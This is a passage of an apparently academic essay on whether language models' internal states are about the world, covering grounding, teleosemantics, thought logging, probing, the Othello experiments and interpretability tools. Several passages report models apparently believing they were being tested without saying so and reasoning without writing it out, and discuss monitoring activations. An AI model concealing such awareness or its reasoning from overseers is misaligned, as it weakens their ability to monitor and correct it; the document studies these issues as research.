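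- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of information, such as the medical rules that the 1970s program MYCIN used to suggest diagnoses.

Only referential grounding connects representations to the world. The other kinds connect one representation to another, so we can always ask what the second one is about. If a vector for "football" is connected to a visual representation of a ball, something still has to make the visual representation about balls. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow one exception, for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people make with them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding bears on the problem but maintains that it remains unsolved.

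A state is referentially grounded only if it carries information about something in the world and was selected for carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models easily meet the first condition. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people, for example, know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written.

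Williams doubts this because people constantly use words for things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. But a model can get information from text without such a correlation. It can learn that the Rhine flows through Basel from people who wrote this while far from the river, as long as they would have written something else if the river had taken a different course.

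### What post-training selects for

The second condition is harder to meet, because pre-training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this immediate function from further functions that a model may perform by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. They think post-training is the clearest source of such functions.

In their example, developers tune a model purely for factual accuracy. Judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. The developers then use direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. Suppose the question is which river flows through Basel, answer A is "the Rhine" and answer B is "the Aare". Let P₀ be the probability the model gave an answer before the tuning, and P the probability it gives now. The method computes

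m = ln(P(A)/P₀(A)) − ln(P(B)/P₀(B))

and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −ln(1/(1 + e^(−βm))),

where the constant β controls how closely the model has to stay to its earlier behaviour. At the start P equals P₀, so m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If tuning raises the probability of "the Rhine" from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers that of "the Aare" from 0.2 to 0.1, m rises to about 1.39. With β set to 1, the loss falls to about 0.22.

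A state that carries information about where rivers flow helps to reduce the loss over many such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tuning preserves or strengthens the state because it carries this information, and that this gives the state the function of carrying it. A state can have this function and still sometimes fail to perform it, as when the model prints that the Aare flows through Basel. The frog's state fails in the same way when dirt triggers it.

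Grindrod finds it odd that post-training should determine whether a model's states have content. He argues that post-training is a relatively marginal procedure and that models could already write impressively without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output is a separate matter from content, since simple animals have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any such states.

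Biology also suggests that a late and modest change can give something a new function. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry mentions penguins, whose flippers descend from wings that natural selection had shaped for flight. Some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function, so flippers are no longer for flying. Similarly, pre-training could build a state that post-training then preserves for a different reason. But if changing a particular state would have made no difference to the judges' choices, post-training didn't select that state for anything.

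### Being right and seeming right

A more serious objection is that judges can reward only what seems true to them. In the formula for the loss, A is the answer the judge preferred, and the river doesn't appear. If most judges believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, tuning would make "Sydney" more probable. So perhaps the function of the model's states is to please judges, not to track the facts.

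A speck of dirt that looks exactly like a fly won't feed a frog, so natural selection acts against the mistake even if the frog never notices it. A model, however, receives the same reward for a convincing falsehood as for a truth.

Williams argues that truth still matters because, when people reject an answer for being false, its falsehood is part of what causes the model to change. This is plausible if the judges look up the answers. They then prefer "Canberra" because it is the capital of Australia, and would have preferred another answer if Australia had a different capital. It is much less plausible if the judges rely on their impressions or the subject is too difficult for them. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their conclusion to areas in which the tuning emphasized accuracy, and they probably need to limit it further, to areas in which the judges could tell whether an answer was true.

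Even if a system's function is to please its judges, training could select for states about the world. If the judges know where the Rhine flows, the system can satisfy them consistently by keeping track of where it flows. But where the judges share a mistake, training would favour states that track the mistake.

The judges also raise a question about original content, which is content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of original content would be circular if it relied on functions that depend on someone's intentions, since intentions already have content. The judges' intentions could create this circularity. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how a model's states acquired their content is a separate question from whether those states have content without an interpreter. The example of sheepdogs supports them.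 Breeders selected the dogs for a purpose, but a dog can see a sheep without a breeder interpreting what it sees. The content of the judges' intentions must come from somewhere else, such as natural selection, but that doesn't make the model's content depend on interpretation.

A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post asks how a language model differs from a simple automatic controller, which engineers also tune until it guides behaviour successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some controllers have states with very simple contents, since they claim only that language models have content, not that the models understand anything. Grindrod notes that Ruth Millikan, a founder of teleosemantics, requires more than a function for content. The system must perform that function using internal states that map onto states of the world.

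### What next-token prediction might select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more descriptions of the world than facts to describe, so it can be more efficient for a model to learn the facts than to memorize the descriptions. Suppose 20 towns stand along a river and writers have 50 ways of saying that one town is upstream of another. There are 190 pairs of towns, which gives 190 × 50 = 9,500 true sentences of this kind. A model could store all of them, or it could store the 20 towns' positions and the 50 phrasings, which is only 70 items.

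Prediction favours the shorter method because it is closely related to compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so one bit if p is 1/2 and three if p is 1/8. Raising the probability of the actual next tokens therefore reduces the number of bits needed to encode the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the most efficient encoding of text about a structured subject reflects whatever produced that structure. Their best evidence is a small model that learned to track the board in Othello from lists of moves alone. They expect similar results only in limited areas, because most text follows much looser rules than a game.

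Grindrod objects that a model could learn to continue text in a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Such a model would presumably predict as well as one trained on English, so successful prediction doesn't require states that are about the world. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the model trained on English lacks such states. The order of the towns explains why people wrote the 9,500 sentences as they did, while nothing comparable would explain the patterns in the artificial language. An externalist can therefore say that the two models' states differ in content even if the models predict equally well.

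But pre-training would not correct a falsehood that people usually write. Williams concludes that the function of a purely pre-trained model is to produce probable text. He allows that such a model might still represent facts about the world, such as which cities are capitals, while computing its prediction. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the correct capital and then move away from it, though whether a model does this is an empirical question.

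Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can give a model a new function. If the prompt contains several examples of a task, such as matching colour names to numerical colour codes, the model may infer what counts as success and adjust its activations accordingly. They count this as a kind of selection. It is weaker than training, since the weights don't change and the model retains nothing after the conversation.

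### Duplicates with different histories

If content depends on history, exact duplicates can differ in content. In the best-known case, described by Donald Davidson in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. He walks and talks like the original, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped any of his states. Classical teleosemantics implies that his states are not about anything. Many people find this unbelievable, and *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* borrows Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* to express their reaction, noting that Swampman has eyes and organs and laughs if you tickle him.

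Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two similar cases for language models. In Swamp LLM, developers give an untrained model random weights, which happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. In Lucky Pre-Training, a model undergoes only pre-training but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that has also had post-training. All three models have the same weights, but their states differ in content:

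| Model | Pre-training | Post-training | States about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Yes | Yes | Those selected at either stage |
| Swamp LLM | No | No | None |
| Lucky Pre-Training | Yes | No | At most those selected in pre-training |

The swamp model fails both conditions, since its states have no connection with the world and no function. The lucky model has a learning history and is connected to the world through its texts. Some of its states are about the world if and only if the argument from pre-training works. Even then, others lack the content that their duplicates in the ordinary model acquired from post-training.

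Unlike the swamp model, an ordinary copy of a trained model has its weights because training selected them in the original, just as an animal inherits a heart and eyes that natural selection shaped in its ancestors.

Landau and Keren explain that, on Shea's view, Swampman's states could soon acquire content, once he began to learn from his successes and failures. A swamp model with fixed weights would not learn this way merely from being used. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give it functions. Their view of prompts seems to imply that it could acquire some content even sooner, in its first conversation, if working out a task from a few examples is a kind of selection.

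An obvious objection is that these differences in content explain nothing, because the three models print the same sentences when given the same prompts and would react the same way if researchers altered their activations. Ramana, a participant in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, makes this point about hearts. Ramana argues that a heart formed by chance in a swamp would still pump blood, and that anyone who denied it had that function would be missing the reason we care about functions.

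Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that content explains more than what a system does next. The ordinary model's states match the course of the Rhine because training preserved states that matched such facts, whereas the swamp model's states match it by coincidence. History also determines what counts as a mistake. If Poland moved its capital and both models went on printing "Warsaw", the ordinary model would fail at its task if it had been tuned for accuracy. On Williams's view, the swamp model would still succeed at predicting what people write.

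This reply shows that history explains something, but not that it explains what engineers want to know. If a company used the lucky model to answer geography questions, "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer regardless of what its training had rewarded.

### The purposes of designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 proposal, would base functions on the purposes for which people design, deploy or use a system, instead of on its training history. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its "deployment function", even if it was trained only to predict text. A component gets its function from what it contributes to this purpose. If a pattern of activity helps the chatbot answer correctly by carrying information about rivers, carrying that information is its function.

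On this proposal, a component can have a function even if nobody knows it exists. Ancient Roman concrete survives in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the plates help it last. The proposal therefore holds that forming the plates was a function of the minerals. Similarly, engineers can give functions to parts of a neural network that they have never examined.

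The proposal still allows for misrepresentation, because a component can fail to make its contribution. Its main advantage is that it fits the work of researchers who look inside models to predict or fix failures, since they mostly care about what a model does now. It also has a different implication for the duplicates, because the swamp model's states could be about rivers from the first day if people used it to answer geography questions.

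But the proposal makes content depend on people in a way that training history does not. Lederman and Mahowald's two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. The same activations could be about rivers in the first team's copy and only about words in the second's. If the second team changed its plans, the content would change even though the model stayed the same. This is not quite the derived content of a fuel gauge, because users don't have to interpret any particular state. Still, it is hard to see how such content could be original, as the content of a frog's states is, since it lasts only as long as somebody has the right purpose.

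Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions might assign functions to the states of some artificial systems. These functions could exist alongside those that come from training. For example, a state might have been selected in training for predicting text and now be useful for answering questions. Someone who said that the state was about the Rhine would then have to say which function they meant.

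### Cameras and robot bodies

Many people think that a language model needs a camera or a body before its states can be about the world. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) defends a version of this view. It argues that a learner must ground some words by connecting them directly with things, and can then learn others from definitions. A dictionary or a language model can supply those definitions even if its own words are not connected to anything.

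Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to be about the world. They argue that post-training can select for such states in a model that receives only text, and that a connection with the world gives a state content only if the system was selected or trained to use that connection.

Their example of a model trained on images is CLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions. CLIP connects representations of words with representations of pictures, which is a very limited form of sensorimotor grounding. But its training rewards only correct matching, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking dogs or rivers rather than patterns in pictures and captions. This doubt is hard to reconcile with their argument from pre-training. If predicting text can favour states that track what the text is about,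 matching photographs of dogs with captions about dogs might also favour states that track dogs.

Other systems attach an image processor to a language model whose weights stay fixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that these systems inherit whatever content the language model already had, and that the connection to the image processor adds nothing to their referential grounding.

Their example of a model with a body is SayCan, a robot controlled partly by a language model. When someone tells it they have spilled a drink, the language model divides the task into steps, such as finding a sponge, and a separate system moves the robot. If the robot drops the sponge, the language model's weights stay the same. So the body gives the language model's states no new function, however often the robot succeeds. This answers the robot reply more precisely than Searle did, by specifying which connections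 with the world matter.

The situation changes when training includes a robot's actions. RT-2 started as a model trained on images and text, and its developers then trained it further to turn camera images and instructions into movements. In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that such systems have become the most interesting cases. They mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images and language with information about the robot's position and movements. They argue that at least some states of these systems persist because those states help the system choose actions that change the world in the intended way.

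Training of this kind could avoid the problem of the judges, because a robot that reaches for a cup that isn't there closes its hand on air, whatever anyone thinks of its performance. The robot's states can acquire the function of tracking cups if the training rewards it for actually holding the cup, but if it is rewarded only for reproducing recorded human movements, they may have the function of imitating those movements. With either kind of training, the robot's word "Rhine" would still be connected to the river mainly through texts and the people who judged the answers.

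## Reading content from internal states that are hard to interpret

The developers of a language model can inspect all of its weights and activations, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But if the content of the model's states also depends on its training history and on the things its texts were about, the weights and activations alone don't settle what the model believes. Chalmers discusses this objection to his own project of inferring a system's beliefs and goals from its internal states.

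### A log of a machine's thoughts

A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, toward a proposition, such as that it will rain. Chalmers argues that to understand what an AI system will do, researchers need to know its propositional attitudes and not just which concepts are active in it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents that a war has broken out, it matters a great deal whether it believes this or has it as a goal.

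Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging". A thought logger would take a full description of an AI system, perhaps together with facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. In his example, the log for a chess program shows that it has the goal of winning, judges with a probability of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. No log could list every attitude, because a system that believes one proposition arguably also believes endless others that follow trivially from it. A practical log would list only the currently active judgements or the most important ones. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers uses a broad sense of "attitude", in which even a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70.

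Current methods are a long way from this. One difficulty is telling which concepts belong together. If a story mentions that Greg lives in Italy and Anna in Norway, a list of four active concepts doesn't reveal who lives where. Chalmers describes a 2024 study in which Feng and colleagues trained three probes, which are small classifiers that recover some property from a network's activations. One recognized names, another recognized countries, and the third detected which name a model had bound to which country. Together, the probes could recover "Greg lives in Italy", but only because the researchers had decided beforehand to look for propositions of that kind.

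### What to do about the surroundings

Suppose a thought logger runs on the two models with identical weights, one trained beside our Rhine and the other beside its duplicate. If the logger can access only weights and activations, it will produce the same entries for both. According to externalists, the entries should differ, because the models' states are about different rivers. Chalmers sees three ways to deal with this.

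The logger could also take facts about the surroundings as input. Chalmers admits that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify these facts, and that some may be unknown. For a language model, the list could be very long, since it might include where each training text came from and whom its writer meant by "George Smith".

Another option is to log only narrow content, which the two models share. This may be enough to predict what a model will print, but the entries no longer identify particular things. To check whether the river called "Rhine" in the training texts flows through a city called "Basel", someone would have to find out which river the texts were about, which requires the facts about the surroundings.

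The logger could also mix the two, using facts about the surroundings when they are available and otherwise descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water". Chalmers thinks that this would usually lose little explanatory power. But a description can pick out the wrong thing. Luke knows of Peano only from a false sentence saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete, so the description in the log would pick out Gödel, who did prove it. "Around here" is also unclear for a program that runs in several data centres. And a mixed log could list one belief twice or hide a contradiction, because nothing in it would identify water with the clear liquid.

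Taking a system's surroundings into account when reading its states may be easier in practice than Twin Earth suggests. There is only one Rhine, for example, and the facts that do vary from case to case are mostly local. Suppose an agent instructed to break into a server is in the same internal state in two cases, but in one the server is a dummy that researchers set up for a safety test, and in the other it belongs to a real company. The agent's activations might show that it takes the exercise to be a test. But which server its plan is about depends on where its network connection leads, which an engineer can look up.

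### Harding's three criteria

Whatever a logger takes in, researchers first have to establish that a given state represents anything. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the model's input:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
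- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Many philosophers already accept these conditions in some form. She aims to turn them into experiments, not to offer a new theory of content.

Probes test the first criterion. Let Z be the property, for instance whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and h the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

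I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's average loss, measured in bits, is at least as large as the remaining uncertainty. So a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. If representing something were only a matter of carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire, this would almost settle the question. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on such a theory there is no special barrier to language models' representing the world.

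Interventions test the second criterion. Harding proposes removing the information about Z from the activations, leaving everything else as it was, and checking that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If researchers remove the information about grammatical number, each should get close to 50%. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output has changed, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so this change is no evidence that they removed the information about number.

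It is hard to change the information about one property without changing anything else, because one pattern of activations can carry information about many properties. Harding suggests using further probes to check that the information about other properties hasn't changed, and comparing the effect with that of random alterations of the same size. Nobody can check every property, though. If two properties always vary together in the data and no intervention can separate them, she allows that there may be no fact about which of them the pattern represents.

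Her test for misrepresentation applies when a model makes a mistake. Suppose the model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher alters the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving the rest unchanged. If BERT now rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word.

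Some philosophers would drop this third criterion, the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself, so a test for representation needn't mention errors. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for beliefs and instead requires accuracy, coherence, use and uniformity across topics. Chalmers treats the possibility of error as a condition on any adequate theory of content, not something that helps determine what a particular state represents.

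The test of correction is still useful to engineers because it can explain a particular failure, but someone has to supply the right answer. If a model prints "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, altering its state towards "Canberra" makes it better at geography and perhaps worse at predicting what people write. Whether the original state was mistaken depends on which of these is the model's task. Harding stipulates the task and deliberately sets aside the question of what makes a model's states about the world at all. Answering that question still requires an account of the task, such as one based on the functions that training selected.

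### A network that has never seen a board

The clearest experiments on these questions concern the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times.

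Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained small transformers on lists of moves from Othello games. Each move is one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The network receives only the token numbers, with no information about the rules, the colours or which squares are adjacent. One network learned from championship games between people, and another from games in which a program chose legal moves at random.

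The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes compute weighted sums of the activations, while nonlinear probes have an extra layer and can detect more complicated patterns. A probe that classified every square as empty would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random legal games |
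|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | none | about 112,000 | 20 million |
| Top prediction illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Lowest error of a linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Lowest error of a nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Memorization can't explain the second network's legal moves. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games, but left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That network's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

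The column for the untrained network matters because a list of moves already determines the position. If a network merely stored the whole list in its activations, a powerful enough probe could apply the rules of Othello itself and recover the board. The nonlinear probes evidently couldn't do this with the untrained network, since they misclassified a quarter of the squares. So most of the computation that turns moves into a position happens in the trained network rather than in the probe.

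To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues altered activations in the middle of a computation. Suppose the probe classifies the disc on square E6 as white. They changed the activations x step by step in the direction that made the probe more likely to classify it as black:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's loss measured against the altered board and α sets the size of the step. The list of moves and the weights stayed the same. They repeated the alteration in five successive layers, because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original disc from information they hadn't touched. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which many layers write the position while others are already using it. It also notes that altering a single layer had some effect.

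For an altered board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's unaltered predictions. In 1,000 further cases, they changed the activations to represent positions that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network still predicted moves that fitted these positions, although none like them had occurred in training.

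This is strong evidence for information and use. Li and colleagues didn't test misrepresentation in Harding's sense, which requires correcting an incorrect position, because they made correct positions incorrect. The network trained on championship games would suit her test, because about one in twenty of its top predictions is illegal. Researchers could select the illegal predictions for which the probe also finds a wrong position, alter the activations until the probe finds the correct one, and see whether the illegal prediction disappears. If it does, the network had misrepresented the position. If it doesn't, either the probe had misclassified the activations or the error occurred in a later step.

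### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded from the failure of their linear probes that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Neel Nanda and colleagues overturned this conclusion in 2023. They instead described each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes succeeded. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that a linear probe using this description reached 99.4% accuracy on a network trained only on moves.

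Simple algebra explains the difference. Let a be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when a × t = 1. A linear probe can only compute a sum such as

w₁a + w₂t + b,

which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The black cases are a = t = 1 and a = t = −1, and adding the two sums gives 2b, so b must be positive. The white cases are a = 1, t = −1 and a = −1, t = 1, and their sums also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both requirements, even though a and t together determine the colour. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) observes, people picture the board in black and white, while the network has to predict moves for each side in turn.

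*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Nanda and colleagues also showed that adjusting activations along these linear directions was enough to change the predicted moves. They also found linear directions that represent which discs a move flips. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later studies support a two-step procedure in which the network first updates the position and then computes the legal moves from it.

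The original probes and interventions both succeeded with the labels "black" and "white", but that didn't establish that these were the best labels. The argument for "mine" and "theirs" is that they match the form in which the network stores the information. However, they also suggest that the network has a side in the game, which the evidence doesn't support. The network predicts both players' moves, so "belongs to the player about to move" would be a safer description.

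### A board, or only a list of moves

A sceptic can doubt that the state is about a board at all. The moves determine the position, so any state that correlates with a given position correlates just as well with a fact about the tokens, namely that they form one of the lists that lead to that position. Perhaps the network represents only a classification of lists.

The experiment with unreachable positions counts against the simplest sceptical view, that the network's internal state stands for a class of move lists. No list of legal moves leads to such a position, so the altered state has no class of lists to stand for, yet the network predicted suitable moves. The sceptic can reply that the state consists of 64 separate classifications of move lists, one for each square. Many lists leave E6 with the opponent, for example, and the researchers simply produced a combination of classifications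 that no single list satisfies. But these classifications now have the same structure as the squares of a board, and the network combines them according to the lines on which the squares lie. The sceptic's account and the board account differ only on what the structure is about.

The network's structure doesn't determine which of them is right, or even which token stands for which square. Rotating the board by half a turn or flipping it along either diagonal leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged. At least four ways of matching tokens to squares therefore fit the rules equally well, much as there were eight ways to match the ring of states to the colours. The fourth token stands for A4 by human convention. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds that probes and interventions are tools people use to test hypotheses about the network and aren't part of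 the system itself.

The history of each network's training data might help determine what its states are about. In the championship games, players looked at boards and chose moves partly based on where the discs lay, so a causal chain runs from those boards to the weights of the network trained on those games. A program generated the random games, so the only "board" behind them was a record in a computer's memory. Someone who thinks history determines content could hold that the states of the network trained on championship games are about arrangements of discs and those of the network trained on random games are not, although both networks track positions in much the same way.

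Where a particular list of moves came from could also matter. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells the findings as a story about a bird that calls out moves while you play Othello. The moves are nearly always legal in your game, and you discover that the bird has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches your board. It is natural to take the seeds to be about your game, because the bird was following only that game. Similarly, if someone types the moves of a game in a café into the network, there is some reason to say that the network's states are about the board in the café.

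A theory that bases content on what the network's success depends on would need cases in which the physical board differs from the position the listed moves should produce. Suppose a player forgets to flip a disc, nobody notices, and both players continue from the resulting board. Some later moves will be illegal according to the list but legal on the board. A network trained on many such games might predict moves better by inferring from those later moves which disc was wrong. Its success would then depend on matching the physical board. As far as anyone knows, the games Li and colleagues used contained no such differences, so nothing in training favoured states about boards over states about what the moves entail. The experiments support the claim that the network represents a position in the game, in a sense that covers positions on a wooden board, in a grid of seeds or in a computer record.

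Even this may apply only to the task of predicting moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether networks that had learned Othello would rely on the board position when learning a new task. The researchers trained the networks a little further on small datasets with randomly generated outputs, then examined what outputs they gave for other games. A network that relied on the board position should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position. The networks did not do this, although they had predicted legal moves nearly 100% of the time. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a frog's state can be about flies even if the frog uses it only to aim its tongue. But it is evidence against the network having a general picture of the board that it can use for any purpose.

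### How the methods can mislead

Researchers know the rules of Othello, can compute the true position after every move, and know in advance what to look for. They have none of these advantages for most states of a large language model.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns against the common mistake of inferring from a successful probe that the model uses what the probe found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe many studies between 2016 and 2019 that found a wide range of information in activations, but a network may not use all of it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that networks encode linguistic properties they don't need for their training task. They mention a parallel in human vision, where researchers can detect an object's category in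 many parts of the visual system, but only some of these signals predict how the person classifies it.

Interventions can mislead too. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once. If researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect isn't a good guide to what the region does. In language models, later components can partly make up for an attention head that researchers have switched off. An intervention therefore shows that a component matters under the test conditions, but the result may fit several accounts of what the component contributes.

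Researchers don't specify in advance which features a sparse autoencoder should find, but the results depend partly on how they set it up. Hu and colleagues report that individual features can also be unstable across training runs, even when the larger spaces they lie in are reproducible. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why some ambiguity is unavoidable. If the mood of a text and its topic always change together in the data, no method can determine from those data which one a feature tracks. They compare this to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

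Someone also has to label the features. Just under half the features from the autoencoder that found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet seemed interpretable, but Claude itself did the interpreting, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable. He adds that other bridges could also activate the bridge feature, so even this well-known label was only approximately right.

Researchers usually score a feature's automatic label by checking whether it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. Joshi and colleagues note that these scores can be high even on such random structure.

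An untrained network turns the same token into the same starting vector every time, so its activations for texts that mention the Rhine have something in common. An autoencoder can isolate this common element as a feature, and the label "mentions of the Rhine" will then predict very well when the feature is active. The label is true of the inputs even though the network has never learned to do anything with them. Linear probes on the untrained Othello network likewise did much better than always guessing "empty". A high score for a label therefore supports a claim about content only if a trained network does clearly better than an untrained one, and even then researchers have to show that the network uses the feature.

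### Translating activity into text

Several methods from 2026 produce words directly from a model's activations. Anthropic's Jacobian lens measures how small changes at an intermediate layer affect later computation, averages these effects over many positions in many texts, and uses the result to list words that a state inclines the model towards. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that gives less weight to groups of activations that yield poor lists and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it more reliably recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The lens has the advantage of relying on a state's effects and not only on its correlations. But a state that inclines a model towards the word "Rhine" may be about the word rather than the river.

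Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to examine. One copy learns to turn an activation into a description, and the other learns to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so in its output. The researchers supported this finding with other methods.

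*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why such tools have become urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less about its reasoning from what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly for a complete account of how its models work, now prioritises research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including ways to monitor a model's internal activations directly. Lindsey adds that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

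What would make such a translation correct? Accurate reconstruction is not enough. Let V(h) be the description of an activation h, and R(d) the activation that the second copy reconstructs from a description d. Now let s be the operation of exchanging "Rhine" and "Rhône" in any text, and replace the two copies with

V′(h) = s(V(h)) and R′(d) = R(s(d)).

Exchanging the names twice restores the original text, so

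R′(V′(h)) = R(s(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

The new pair reconstructs every activation exactly as well as the old one, but its descriptions name the wrong river. This is a practical case of Putnam's permutation argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Both copies start out using English in the ordinary way, and they would not swap two names without a special cause. So their starting point, rather than the reward, keeps the descriptions in ordinary English.

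Comparing the descriptions with known facts gives some independent support. The descriptions mention traits of a user, such as occupation, that someone could infer from the conversation, and they became more informative during training in all three models the researchers examined. This shows that the activations carry the information. But the copy that writes the descriptions is itself a language model and can draw on facts it learned in training. If an activation encodes only that the text is about a river in Basel, the copy could add that the river rises in the Alps, which would be true of the river but not part of the state.

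A better test would use the second copy to intervene. Suppose a description includes the claim that the user is probably a tester. Researchers could change "a tester" to "a member of the public", convert the edited description into an activation, insert it into the original model and see whether the model behaves as it does with members of the public. They would also have to check that an equally large but irrelevant change to the description had no such effect. Success would meet Harding's criterion of use. It would also help distinguish a belief from a passing thought, since a model that only considered that it might be being tested should behave differently from one that was convinced of it.

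None of these tests would reveal whether the state concerns our Rhine or its duplicate, but a translation may not have to. The copy that writes the descriptions learned the word "Rhine" from the same texts as the model it describes. If both get their reference from those texts, the word in the description will refer to whatever the state is about, on either planet, and a reader in the same linguistic community will understand it correctly without having to find out which river it is. This doesn't help with names whose reference depends on the particular conversation. If a bank has two customers called Samuel and the description of its model's state is "Samuel has missed a payment", someone has to check the bank's records to find out which of them the state is about.

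## Interpreters, and concepts unlike ours

A researcher who labels a model's state "the user is probably a tester" is interpreting the model. Interpretivists hold that a state has a certain content because the best interpretation of the whole system would give it that content. This reverses the order people naturally assume, in which the state already has a content and the label describes it correctly or incorrectly.

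### What an interpreter may look at

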